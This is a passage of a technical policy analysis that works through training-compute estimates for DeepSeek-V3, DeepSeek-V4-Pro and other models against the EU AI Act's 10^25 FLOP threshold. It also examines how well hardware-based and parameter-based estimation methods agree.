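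So DeepSeek probably calculated the hours from a typical speed instead of adding them up from a log. If it did, multiplying the hours by the speed gives the operations per token times the tokens again, and the two rows had to agree. The hours would also leave out restarts and idle time, which makes them convenient for estimating compute, but a regulator couldn't use them to check the token count independently.

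### Half the attention matrix or all of it

The two speeds describe the same run. They differ because there are two ways to count the operations in attention.

The model calculates a score for each pair of tokens in an input to relate them to each other. With 4,096 tokens, the scores form a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, called the attention matrix. A language model doesn't use later text, so it needs only the scores on one side of the diagonal. A "causal" count includes only that half, while a "non-causal" count includes the whole matrix, as NVIDIA's count for Llama 3.1 405B did.

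The model's dimensions are public, so the difference is easy to check. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers with 128 attention heads each, which are parallel copies of the attention calculation. For each pair of tokens, a head works with 192 numbers to get the score and 128 more to apply it. In training, which takes three times the operations of the forward pass, one token therefore needs

- whole matrix: 3 × 61 × 2 × 4,096 × 128 × (192 + 128) ≈ 6.1 × 10^10 FLOP
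- half the matrix: about 3.1 × 10^10 FLOP

The rest of the model needs about 6 × 37 billion = 222 billion FLOP per token. This brings the total to about 253 billion counting half the attention matrix, or 283 billion counting all of it. The first total is close to DeepSeek's 250 billion, and the second is close to the 280 billion that the higher speed implies.

| Attention counted | FLOP per token | Speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | MFU |
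|---|---|---|---|
| Half the matrix | 250 billion | 385 | 38.9% |
| Whole matrix | 280 billion | 432 | 43.7% |

Each chip processes about 1,540 tokens per second in both rows.

The lower count is better for training compute because current software skips most of the unneeded half of the attention calculation, and skipped operations don't count as compute. The higher count overstates the total by only 12%, which is within the EU's 30% margin if the other errors are small.

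How attention is counted matters more when comparing developers. Meta reports an MFU of 41% for its largest set-up with short inputs, but doesn't say how it counted attention. Whether DeepSeek's run looks more or less efficient than Meta's depends on which of the two counting methods is used for DeepSeek.

Longer inputs widen the gap. With inputs of 131,072 tokens, counting the whole attention matrix would give 1.8 times as many operations per token as counting half of it. The ratio would pass the 1.86 limit at about 180,000 tokens. A developer that trained a model of this design mostly on such long inputs would have to count attention operations correctly.

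The shortcut used for the Llama models, 6 × layers × input length × width, underestimates DeepSeek-V3's attention compute. It gives 6 × 61 × 4,096 × 7,168 ≈ 1.1 × 10^10 FLOP per token, about a third of the correct figure. The shortcut works only when the heads together are as wide as the model, and DeepSeek-V3's are much wider. Attention adds 14% to the simple formula's result, compared with 5% using the shortcut.

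### What the later stages add

After pre-training, DeepSeek trained the model on longer inputs for 2,000 steps, half of them with inputs of 32,768 tokens and half with 131,072. Each step covered about 62.9 million tokens, so each half covered 62.9 billion. Counting half the attention matrix, this took

- parameters: 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 125.8 × 10^9 ≈ 0.28 × 10^23 FLOP
- attention, 32,768 tokens: 62.9 × 10^9 × 2.46 × 10^11 ≈ 0.15 × 10^23 FLOP
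- attention, 131,072 tokens: 62.9 × 10^9 × 9.82 × 10^11 ≈ 0.62 × 10^23 FLOP

The sum is 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, about 3% of the pre-training total. This stage used 119,000 GPU-hours, which implies that the GPUs ran at about 25% of their 16-bit peak speed. Applying the pre-training speed to those hours would therefore overstate its compute by more than half, but would barely change the total.

At 385 trillion FLOP/s, the 5,000 GPU-hours of fine-tuning would add only 0.007 × 10^24 FLOP, or 0.2%. The EU's cumulative total also includes the compute used to generate private training examples, and DeepSeek used an early R1 model to write some of them. DeepSeek doesn't report the GPU-hours for this, but they were probably few, since creating the examples for R1 itself took only 5,000.

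DeepSeek also repeated some steps of the forward pass to save memory. The largest was expanding the compressed data that its attention layers store, which takes

2 × 61 × (1,536 × 128 × 192 + 512 × 128 × 256) ≈ 6.7 × 10^9 FLOP per token

That is less than 3% of the total, and the EU guidelines allow developers to leave it out.

The stages total about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or slightly more with the small extra module that learned to predict a second token. If the true total is 3.8 × 10^24, estimates between 2.9 × 10^24 and 5.4 × 10^24 are within the margin. All four estimates from measured data are in this range.

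### Two peak speeds for one chip

The European Commission asks for a chip's peak speed but doesn't name a number format. An H800's peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about 1,978 trillion with 8-bit numbers.

If the developer measured utilisation, the choice makes no difference, because a higher peak comes with a lower utilisation:

- 16-bit peak: 989 × 38.9% ≈ 385 trillion FLOP/s
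- 8-bit peak: 1,978 × 19.5% ≈ 385 trillion FLOP/s

The MFU and the peak throughput have to refer to the same number format. Zhao and colleagues state that they calculated MFU from the 16-bit peak. Multiplying 38.9% by the 8-bit peak would give 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, twice the correct result.

An assumed utilisation stays the same when the peak speed doubles, so the estimate doubles too. The table uses all 2.788 million GPU-hours, as an outsider probably would. At 16-bit peak speed, the chips would have performed 2.788 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 9.93 × 10^24 FLOP in that time.

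| Assumed utilisation | 16-bit peak (FLOP) | 8-bit peak (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.99 × 10^24 | 3.97 × 10^24 |
| 30% | 2.98 × 10^24 | 5.96 × 10^24 |
| 40% | 3.97 × 10^24 | 7.94 × 10^24 |
| 50% | 4.96 × 10^24 | 9.93 × 10^24 |
| 60% | 5.96 × 10^24 | 1.19 × 10^25 |

Assuming 30%, 40% or 50% utilization gives an estimate within the margin with the 16-bit peak, but only 20% does with the 8-bit peak. With the 8-bit peak, the Commission's usual 50% puts the model just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which it would cross at 50.4%.

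That 50% estimate is also implausible in itself. Half of the 8-bit peak equals the full 16-bit peak, so each chip would have had to average 989 trillion FLOP/s for the entire run, whereas DeepSeek measured 385 trillion.

### Why the "wrong" peak works better

DeepSeek did most of its arithmetic in 8-bit, so the 8-bit peak looks like the correct choice. It kept attention and the output table in higher precision, along with some minor operations. Per token, the two main exceptions account for

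- attention, half the matrix: 3.1 × 10^10 FLOP
- output table: 6 × 128,000 × 7,168 ≈ 0.55 × 10^10 FLOP

That is about 15% of the 250 billion, which leaves 85% in 8-bit. A chip that did 85% of its operations at 1,978 trillion FLOP/s and 15% at 989 trillion would average

1 / (0.85 / 1,978 + 0.15 / 989) ≈ 1,720 trillion FLOP/s

This is the most accurate peak speed for the run, but assuming 50% utilisation still gives 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the true total, mainly because 50% is too high.

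Shorter numbers speed up multiplication, but a chip also spends time on other things. Suppose a chip spends half its time multiplying 16-bit numbers at full speed and the other half waiting for data, so its utilisation is 50%. Switching to 8-bit numbers halves the multiplication time, so the same work takes 75% as long. The chip now does a third more operations per second, but its peak has doubled, so utilisation falls to 33%.

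Something similar probably happened with DeepSeek-V3. The chips spent about 2 seconds of each 20-second training step idle, waiting for other chips to pass on their results. DeepSeek also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle communication. Faster multiplication does little to reduce either the idle time or the number of units needed for communication.

The usual stock values also come from an earlier period. Epoch AI's date from 2022, when large models normally trained with 16-bit numbers, and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes its own run as the first to show that 8-bit training works at extremely large scale. A stock value should go with the kind of peak speed it was measured against, which for DeepSeek-V3 is the 16-bit peak, even though most of the arithmetic was 8-bit.

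### The JRC study's advice

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommend that estimates for ordinary runs use the peak speed for the number format the developer used. When several processes with different formats share a GPU and monitoring tools can't separate them, they recommend the peak speed for the smallest format. They admit that this may overestimate compute, but consider that acceptable in a rule meant to catch risky models.

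DeepSeek-V3 doesn't quite fit either case, because a single training process mixed the formats. If its developer followed the study's advice and used a utilisation measured against the same peak, the estimate would not be distorted. If the developer followed the advice but assumed 50% utilisation, the estimate would be 2.6 times the true total and would break the European Commission's accuracy condition, which allows an overstatement of at most 43%.

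The advice is reasonable for screening, when a regulator wants a list of models that might exceed the threshold and plans to examine each one more closely. But it is a poor basis for the figure a developer reports. The simplest solution is to report the measured speed in FLOP/s, as Zhao and colleagues do, because the calculation then doesn't need a peak speed.

Erben and colleagues also suggest combining a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate by taking their harmonic mean, an average that stays closer to the lower figure. For the simple formula and 50% of the 8-bit peak, it is

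2 / (1 / 3.29 + 1 / 9.93) ≈ 4.9, or 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP

For DeepSeek-V3, the average of the two figures is within the margin, although one of them is far outside it. Reporting only the average would hide a threefold difference that a regulator ought to see.

### Counting parameters that do no work

The Commission's version of the simple formula, which is only for dense models, uses the total parameter count. Applied to DeepSeek-V3, it gives

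6 × 671 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 5.96 × 10^25 FLOP

This estimate is 18 times the one based on active parameters and would put the model far above the EU threshold. It is also physically impossible, because even at full 8-bit speed the chips could have performed only 1.99 × 10^25 FLOP in the reported GPU-hours, a third of the estimate.

The model's design explains the extra operations. Of DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers, 58 each contain 257 sub-networks, called experts. One expert in each of these layers processes every token, and the model selects another eight for each token from the remaining 256.

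- one expert: 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 ≈ 44 million parameters
- all experts: 58 × 257 × 44 million ≈ 656 billion
- experts used for one token: 58 × 9 × 44 million ≈ 23 billion

The other 14 billion or so active parameters are outside these experts. Each token uses only 9 of the 257 experts in each of those layers, but the total-parameter formula still counts six operations per token for every parameter in the other 248.

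Counting the whole attention matrix, like counting inactive parameters, may include operations that the chips skipped. However, some software does calculate the whole matrix. This non-causal count is a known convention that changes the figure by 12% here, so a reader who knows which convention a developer used can convert one figure into the other. No training software sends every token through all 257 experts of a model like this one, because the design is meant to avoid that work. Zhao and colleagues put training compute at 250 billion FLOP per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, which has far fewer parameters in total.

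The law's threshold is for operations. The total parameter count is arguably a better indicator of what a model can do, since training eventually updates all the experts, and that may be a reason to regulate by parameter count as well.

A developer has little reason to count total instead of active parameters on purpose, because doing so raises the estimate. A company that modifies someone else's model might have a reason, because it counts as a provider in the EU once it uses more than a third of the original's compute. That threshold is about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original's compute is estimated from active parameters (a third of 3.8 × 10^24), and about 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP if it is estimated from total parameters (a third of 5.96 × 10^25). A company that used total parameters for the original and active parameters for its own work could do more than 15 times as much training before it appeared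 to reach the threshold.

### Which estimates are compatible

The table shows the ratio between each pair of estimates, which are given in units of 10^24 FLOP. The estimate from operations per token and the one from 385 trillion FLOP/s are nearly identical, so they share the 3.7 entry.

| | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 59.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3: simple formula, active parameters | 1.13 | 1.26 | 1.51 | 3.0 | 18 |
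| 3.7: operations per token, or 385 trillion FLOP/s | | 1.12 | 1.34 | 2.7 | 16 |
| 4.1: 432 trillion FLOP/s | | | 1.20 | 2.4 | 14 |
| 5.0: 50% of 16-bit peak | | | | 2.0 | 12 |
| 9.9: 50% of 8-bit peak | | | | | 6.0 |

Any two estimates from 3.3 to 5.0 × 10^24 pass the 1.86 test, but no pair that includes 9.9 or 59.6 × 10^24 does. The lower estimates are all within the margin if the true total is between 3.47 and 4.27 × 10^24, and the best estimate of 3.8 × 10^24 is near the middle of that range.

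An outsider who had only the GPU-hours could defend the estimate of 5.0 × 10^24, but DeepSeek could not, because it measured its training speed. Nobody who had read the technical report could defend the estimate of 9.9 × 10^24, because the report gives the active parameters and the tokens as well as the GPU-hours. All the defensible estimates put the model in the same legal class, above 10^23 and below 10^25.

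### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on the pre-trained version of DeepSeek-V3, in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a further 147,000 H800 GPU-hours of training: 101,000 for a preliminary model called R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating training examples and 41,000 for R1 itself. That is about 5% of V3's hours, whereas Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training took about 20% of R1's compute. Even at full 16-bit speed, the extra hours would add only 147,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 0.52 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 4.3 × 10^24. The real addition was probably much smaller, because this kind of training involves generating a lot of text, which uses chips inefficiently. But if the chips are assumed to run at 50% of their 8-bit peak, the extra hours raise the estimate above the EU threshold. Excluding V3's own fine-tuning, R1 took 2.93 million GPU-hours,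 which gives 2.93 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 1,978 × 10^12 × 0.50 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP.

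## DeepSeek-V4-Pro: three per cent below the line

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts language model that DeepSeek released in April 2026. The standard formula gives a training compute of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the EU's 10^25 threshold. But the formula leaves out several kinds of work that the European Commission expects developers to count. Counting that work raises the estimate to roughly 1.05 to 1.24 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model is probably above the threshold. A reported figure of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP would still be within the 30% margin.

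The difference matters to DeepSeek partly because it releases the model under an open-source licence. The European Commission exempts some open-source models from transparency duties, but not those with systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, report serious incidents and secure them against attack. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

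### What DeepSeek disclosed

The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes the model's design in detail:

- Parameters: 1.6 trillion, of which 49 billion are active
- Training tokens: 33 trillion
- Layers: 61, with a width of 7,168
- Experts: 385 in each layer, of which each token uses 7
- Input length: about 4,000 tokens at first, then 16,000, 64,000 and 1 million
- Tokens per training step: up to 94.4 million

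DeepSeek published the GPU-hours for every training stage of DeepSeek-V3. Its account of V4-Pro's pre-training gives no GPU-hours, chip count or utilisation, and its technical documentation (DeepSeek, 2026) lists no training hardware or compute either. Only the architecture-based estimates can therefore be tested.

Even the type of chip is uncertain. In *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (Unemployment Labs, November 2026), Will DePue searched released models for numerical traces of the hardware that created their initial parameters. He matched the smaller V4-Flash to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which are much faster than the H800s DeepSeek used for V3. He cautions that the match is evidence, but not proof, that Blackwell chips also trained the model.

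GPU-hours alone wouldn't show whether training compute reached 10^25 FLOP. At the 385 trillion FLOP/s that DeepSeek measured for V3, or 38.9% utilisation, 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP would take 7.0 million H800 hours. The same hours at 40.1% utilisation would give 10^25 FLOP, so an estimator would need to know the utilisation to within about one percentage point.

### Rounding doesn't reach the threshold

The standard formula with the published figures gives

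6 × 49 × 10^9 × 33 × 10^12 ≈ 9.70 × 10^24 FLOP

"49 billion" could mean anything from 48.5 to 49.5 billion, and "33 trillion" anything from 32.5 to 33.5 trillion:

- lowest: 6 × 48.5 × 10^9 × 32.5 × 10^12 ≈ 9.46 × 10^24 FLOP
- highest: 6 × 49.5 × 10^9 × 33.5 × 10^12 ≈ 9.95 × 10^24 FLOP

Both are below 10^25. With 49 billion active parameters, the formula reaches the threshold at 34.0 trillion tokens, one trillion more than DeepSeek used.

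But the Commission offers the formula only for some dense models. V4-Pro isn't dense, so an estimator has to count its operations piece by piece.

### The input table

The input table needs almost no arithmetic, so its parameters shouldn't be in the count. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro* gives a vocabulary of 129,280 tokens, which makes the table 129,280 × 7,168 ≈ 0.93 billion parameters. If DeepSeek's figure of 49 billion parameters included the table, the formula's estimate would be about 2% too high.

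It probably doesn't. The published dimensions give these active parameters:

- experts: 61 × 7 × 3 × 7,168 × 3,072 ≈ 28.2 billion
- main attention tables: 61 × (7,168 × 1,536 + 1,536 × 65,536 + 16 × 4,096 × 1,024 + 16,384 × 7,168) ≈ 18.1 billion
- tables that compress and select earlier text: about 1.4 billion
- output table: 129,280 × 7,168 ≈ 0.93 billion
- routing and other small tables: about 0.25 billion

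The unrounded total is 48.85 billion. Including the input table would bring it to 49.8 billion, which would normally be rounded to 50 billion. Using 48.85 billion lowers the formula's result only slightly, to 9.67 × 10^24 FLOP.

### The extra prediction module

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with a small extra module that predicts the token after the next one. The module combines the main model's internal result with the next token, then passes both through one more layer and the output table. DeepSeek kept this design from V3.

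The module's parameters aren't in the 49 billion. Per token, it uses

- experts: 7 × 3 × 7,168 × 3,072 ≈ 0.46 billion
- attention tables: about 0.30 billion
- the table that combines the two inputs: 2 × 7,168 × 7,168 ≈ 0.10 billion
- the output table, for a second time: 0.93 billion

That comes to about 1.80 billion parameters, and training them on 33 trillion tokens takes

6 × 1.80 × 10^9 × 33 × 10^12 ≈ 0.36 × 10^24 FLOP

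This raises the total to 10.03 × 10^24, just over the threshold. More than half of the increase comes from the output table, which is easy to overlook because it adds no new parameters.

DeepSeek gave the module's errors a weight of 0.3 for most of the run and 0.1 near the end. The weight makes the resulting updates smaller but doesn't reduce the number of operations.

The compute used to train the module should count, because the module's errors pass back through the main model and change its parameters, so the compute contributes directly to updates. A developer might argue that the module is an "auxiliary model", whose training the Commission lets developers leave out. But the Commission's examples are reward models and value functions, which score a model's output from outside.

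### Attention

V4-Pro doesn't compare each token with every earlier one. It first compresses the earlier text into a smaller number of entries:

- 30 layers turn every 4 tokens into one entry, and each token reads at most 1,024 of those entries.
- 31 layers turn every 128 tokens into one entry, and each token reads all of them.
- Every layer also reads the latest 128 tokens uncompressed.

For each entry a token reads, 128 attention heads work with 512 numbers to get a score and 512 to apply it. In training, that takes 3 × 2 × 128 × (512 + 512) ≈ 7.9 × 10^5 FLOP. In a document of 4,096 tokens, counting only earlier text, the average token reads

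- in the 30 layers: 30 × 4,096 / 4 / 2 = 15,360 entries
- in the 31 layers: 31 × 4,096 / 128 / 2 = 496 entries
- uncompressed: 61 × 128 = 7,808 entries

Attention over a total of 23,664 entries takes 1.86 × 10^10 FLOP per token. The rest of the main model takes 6 × 48.85 × 10^9 ≈ 2.93 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so attention adds about 6%.

Attention compute depends on the length of each document rather than the whole input, because DeepSeek packed several documents into each input and blocked attention between them. A short web page therefore needs little attention compute even in an input of 64,000 tokens. The table repeats the calculation for other lengths. Its last two rows include the small component that picks the 1,024 entries, along with that component's backward pass.

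| Document length (tokens) | Attention, FLOP per token | Added to the rest | If all 33 trillion tokens were like this (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.92 × 10^10 | 3% | 0.30 × 10^24 |
| 4,096 | 1.86 × 10^10 | 6% | 0.61 × 10^24 |
| 16,384, reading all entries | 5.60 × 10^10 | 19% | 1.85 × 10^24 |
| 65,536, reading 1,024 entries | 4.86 × 10^10 | 17% | 1.60 × 10^24 |
| 1,048,576, reading 1,024 entries | 32.3 × 10^10 | 110% | 10.7 × 10^24 |

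Early in the run, the model attended to all the compressed entries, which DeepSeek calls dense attention. This makes no difference at 4,096 tokens, because there are only 1,024 entries. At 16,384 tokens, dense attention takes more compute than attention with selection does at 65,536.

DeepSeek trained V4-Flash with dense attention for the first trillion tokens and introduced selection when it lengthened the inputs to 64,000 tokens. For V4-Pro, it says only that the dense stage was longer. It doesn't give the distribution of document lengths or the number of tokens at each input length, so attention is the most uncertain part of the pre-training compute estimate.

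The first row is a cautious minimum. DeepSeek says it particularly emphasised long documents such as scientific papers, so the average token probably came from a document of well over 1,000 tokens. The 65,536 row is a generous estimate for the whole run, since few documents are that long. The final stage could add to that estimate, but attention over 100 billion tokens of million-token documents would take only 0.03 × 10^24 FLOP.

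### The optimiser and the extra routing pass

The standard formula leaves out the optimiser, the procedure that turns the calculated errors into parameter changes. This is usually safe because a conventional optimiser needs only a few operations per parameter at each step. For most of the model, DeepSeek used an optimiser called Muon, which puts each table of changes through ten rounds of matrix multiplication at every step. It does this for all the experts, not just the active ones.

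- one round for one expert table: 4 × 3,072² × 7,168 + 2 × 3,072³ ≈ 3.3 × 10^11 FLOP
- ten rounds for all 61 × 385 × 3 = 70,455 expert tables: about 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP
- 33 × 10^12 / (94.4 × 10^6) ≈ 350,000 steps: about 0.08 × 10^24 FLOP

The optimiser's work is less than 1% of the total, but it closes a quarter of the 3% gap. The real figure is probably slightly higher, because DeepSeek started with smaller steps and so needed more of them. It would be hard to argue that this work doesn't contribute directly to parameter updates.

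DeepSeek also ran an extra forward pass at times, adding 2 operations per parameter per token to the usual 6. When the model's errors suddenly jumped, the training software went back a short way and began choosing each token's experts in advance with a slightly older copy of the parameters, which required the extra pass. It stopped doing this once training had stabilised.

If the mode had covered 10% of the tokens, it would have added 3% to the training compute, enough to reach the threshold by itself. It almost certainly covered much less, because the extra pass lengthened training by about 20% while the mode was on, and DeepSeek calls the overall effect negligible. Covering even 5% of the tokens would have lengthened the run by about 1% and added 0.16 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission exempts recomputation done to save memory, but this pass was done to keep training stable, so it should probably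 count.

### Ten or more specialists, distilled into one model

DeepSeek trained a set of specialist models from the pre-trained model, each for one area such as mathematics, coding or following instructions. Each specialist learned first from example answers and then through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts.

DeepSeek then combined more than ten specialists into the final model by on-policy distillation. The final model (the student) generates an answer, and a specialist (the teacher) computes probabilities for every possible token at each position in that answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The method is called on-policy because the student trains on its own answers.

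The Commission's rules treat these steps differently:

| Step | FLOP per active parameter per token | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the specialists | varies | No, they are distillation parents |
| Student writes answers | 2 | Yes, if the answers aren't public |
| Teacher assesses answers | 2 | Probably, because the exemption covers only training the parent |
| Updating the student | 6 | Yes |

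The steps that count take about 10 × 48.85 × 10^9 ≈ 4.9 × 10^11 FLOP per token, plus attention. The multiplier of 10 assumes that one teacher assesses each answer; if all ten did, it would be 28. DeepSeek sorts its training samples by teacher, which suggests that each answer has only one teacher.

DeepSeek doesn't state how many tokens it used. A hundred billion would add 0.05 × 10^24 FLOP, and a trillion would add 0.49 × 10^24. About 670 billion alone would close the 3% gap. Answers can also be very long, and at a million tokens attention takes more compute than everything else.

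Training the specialists probably took much of the post-training compute, and the exemption excludes all of that training. DeepSeek had finished the previous model, V3.2, with reinforcement learning on the combined model, which would count in full. For V4, it replaced that stage with distillation. *DeepSeek V4*, a web summary of the company's reports, puts V3.2's post-training at more than 10% of the cost of pre-training. A tenth of V4-Pro's pre-training would be about 1 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the gap to the threshold. Whether that compute counts depends on how DeepSeek combined the specialists. If it had averaged their parameters, all their training would count. A specialist's training would also count if the student had started from that specialist's parameters.

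DeepSeek presumably chose distillation because it works better. The company says distillation avoids the loss of performance that often comes with averaging parameters or mixing several kinds of reinforcement learning. But another developer near the threshold could choose it to qualify for the exemption.

### The running total

All figures are in units of 10^24 FLOP. The low case assumes short documents and little distillation, and the high case assumes long documents and a lot of distillation.

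| Item | Low | High | Running total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion | 9.70 | 9.70 | 9.70 | DeepSeek's figures |
| Exact active parameters, without the input table | −0.03 | −0.03 | 9.67 | Author's calculation |
| Extra prediction module | 0.36 | 0.36 | 10.03 | Author's calculation |
| Attention | 0.30 | 1.60 | 10.33 to 11.63 | Author's calculation, assumed document lengths |
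| Optimiser | 0.08 | 0.08 | 10.41 to 11.71 | Author's calculation |
| Extra routing pass | 0.00 | 0.16 | 10.41 to 11.87 | Author's calculation, assumed share of tokens |
| Distillation | 0.05 | 0.49 | 10.46 to 12.36 | Author's calculation, assumed number of tokens |

Even the low case is 5% above the threshold. If DeepSeek rounded the token count up from 32.5 trillion, the low case falls to about 10.3, which is still above the threshold. To stay below 10, a developer would have to leave out more than one item. Leaving out the prediction module brings the low case to 10.1, and leaving out attention as well brings it to 9.8.

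The most likely total is around 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek counted 250 billion FLOP per token for V3, 13% more than the standard formula gives, and the same ratio would put V4-Pro at 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP. This is only a rough check because the two models handle attention differently. DeepSeek must be able to make the same count for V4-Pro, and publishing it would remove most of the uncertainty.

The tally doesn't include the compute used to generate any private synthetic data among the 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek added "agentic data" (examples of models carrying out tasks with tools) late in pre-training. If DeepSeek's own models wrote these examples and they aren't public, the compute used to write them counts too.

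The total has probably grown since April. In August, DeepSeek replaced the first version with V4-Pro-0813, which keeps the same basic structure and adds a module for faster text generation. According to SemiAnalysis, the score without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, rose from 37.7 to 42.7. This improvement suggests further training, which the Commission would treat as part of the same model's lifecycle.

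DeepSeek may already expect the model to fall in the higher class. It commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), and "systemic risk" is the AI Act's term for that class. The title is weak evidence, because a developer could want such an assessment for any advanced model.

### A figure below the threshold can still be accurate enough

A report of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP is within the 30% margin if the true total is between

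0.7 × 9.7 × 10^24 ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 9.7 × 10^24 ≈ 1.26 × 10^25

The tally's whole range, from 1.05 × 10^25 to 1.24 × 10^25, is inside these limits. DeepSeek could therefore report the simple formula's result and meet the accuracy condition even if the high estimate is correct and the model is above the legal threshold. If the true total is 1.1 × 10^25, the margin allows any reported figure from 8.5 × 10^24 to 1.57 × 10^25.

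DeepSeek would still have to notify the Commission if it knew that the total exceeds 10^25. An outsider can defend 9.7 × 10^24 as an approximation, but it is a poor basis for saying that the model is below the threshold. Every sizeable correction raises the figure, and the prediction module alone adds more than enough compute to close the 3% gap.

### Epoch AI's method

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP doesn't include V4-Pro, but the list's newest entries date from 2025. Epoch's preferred method, the operation count, would give about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for V4-Pro. Epoch also counts 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out, and V4-Pro would fit that description.

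For models without such details, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24, and overestimated DeepSeek-V2 by a factor of 4.6. With errors this large, benchmark scores can't show whether a model this close to the line is above or below it.

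## The gap across published models

The largest published comparison of the two estimation methods covers 23 models, and on average the two results differ by a factor of about 1.4. Most of the models worked through above have similar gaps. Assuming 40% utilisation, the hardware-based estimate from GPU-hours is 1.2 times the simple formula's result for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, 1.3 times for Apertus 70B and 1.6 times for Llama 3.1 70B. The gap is much larger for Llama 3.2 1B, at 7.9 times, but other small models also have large gaps.

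### The 23-model comparison

Erben and colleagues used models from Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough for both methods. They give three statistics:

- average ratio between the estimates: about 1.4
- standard deviation of the ratio: 0.68
- R²: 0.897

An average gap of 1.4 is comfortably below 1.86, the largest at which two estimates can both be within the EU's 30% margin. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the individual ratios scatter around the average, is less comforting. The ratio of a higher estimate to a lower one can't be below 1. If all 23 ratios were between 1 and 1.86 and averaged 1.4, the standard deviation could be at most

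√((1.86 − 1.4) × (1.4 − 1)) ≈ 0.43

The reported 0.68 is larger, so at least one model must exceed the limit, and at least one ratio must be about 2.5 or more. If Erben and colleagues instead divided one method's result by the other's, some ratios could be below 1, but at least one pair would still exceed 1.86. The statistics aren't enough to tell how many do. Most of the ratios are probably close to 1, with a few much higher.

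Erben and colleagues don't say which method gave the higher estimate for the 23 models. They expect the hardware method to do so, and call it a "natural ceiling check" because it counts all the computation the chips did. That is a good reason to expect higher estimates, unless the assumed utilisation is too low.

The underlying data is also fairly rough. Epoch AI labels a value "Confident" if it is 90% sure the value is within a factor of three of the truth. When a developer hasn't reported utilisation, Epoch AI uses a figure from comparable models, usually 30% to 50%. When the developer has reported a measured MFU, the two estimates should agree by construction. If the 23 models include some of each kind, the average of 1.4 understates the gap for models with unreported utilisation.

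### What R² leaves out

R² is the share of the variation in one set of estimates that a straight-line fit to the other set accounts for, with 1 meaning a perfect fit. The value of 0.897 means the line fits well, but it doesn't show that the two methods give similar estimates, because a constant factor between them doesn't affect R². If the hardware-based estimate were exactly twice the architecture-based one for every model, R² would be 1 and every pair would exceed the 1.86 limit.

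R² also depends on how much the models differ in size. Suppose the two estimates for a model typically disagree by a factor of two in either direction. On a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold difference counts as 1, a factor of two is about 0.3. Then

R² ≈ 1 − (0.3 / standard deviation of the estimates)²

| Standard deviation of the estimates | On the logarithmic scale | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 100 | 2 | 0.98 |
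| Factor of 10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Factor of 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.43 |

The methods disagree by the same amount in all three rows. R² can therefore be about 0.9 even when the methods typically disagree by a factor of two, as long as the models range from small to very large. The last row applies to a regulator checking models near 10^25 FLOP, because those models all have similar compute.

This assumes a regression on logarithms, which is usual for data that spans several orders of magnitude. On a linear scale, the few largest models would dominate the fit, and R² would be even less informative about the others.

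### The 2022 comparison

Erben and colleagues also cite a 2022 guide by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, which found that the two methods differ by at most a factor of two. Sevilla and his co-author Lennart Heim later worked on the 23-model comparison, so the two sources aren't fully independent.

The evidence was limited, because the team calculated both estimates only for "a few models for which this is feasible". The largest gap they found was a factor of 1.7, which they summarised as "within a factor of 2". Those models all date from 2022 or earlier, and the methods could diverge further on others. The later standard deviation suggests that the gap exceeds a factor of 2 for some of the 23 models.

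The guide's stock values of 30% and 40% utilisation were based on similarly little evidence. The published figures it cites for large language models range from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. It also quotes subjective estimates of 10% for teams that don't try hard to optimise and 25% for large projects that do. Several of the models below had utilisation closer to those two estimates than to 40%.

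### More models, one recipe

The next table applies the same two calculations to models not covered above. The operations column is 6 × active parameters × tokens. The hardware column is GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak 16-bit speed × 40%. The peak 16-bit speed is 989 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 and 312 trillion for the A100.

The figures for the Llama 3 models come from Meta's model cards, and those for Llama 4 come from Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, a copy of Meta's card. The remaining two releases, both from 2026, are EngGPT2, the Italian model by Ciarfaglia and colleagues, and *Neurograf v1* (2026), a family of five Romanian models with 160 million to 6 billion parameters. For these two, the operations column gives the developers' own totals, which should match an operation count because both teams measured MFU.

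| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | GPU-hours | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware at 40% (FLOP) | Ratio | Spread above 1.86? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
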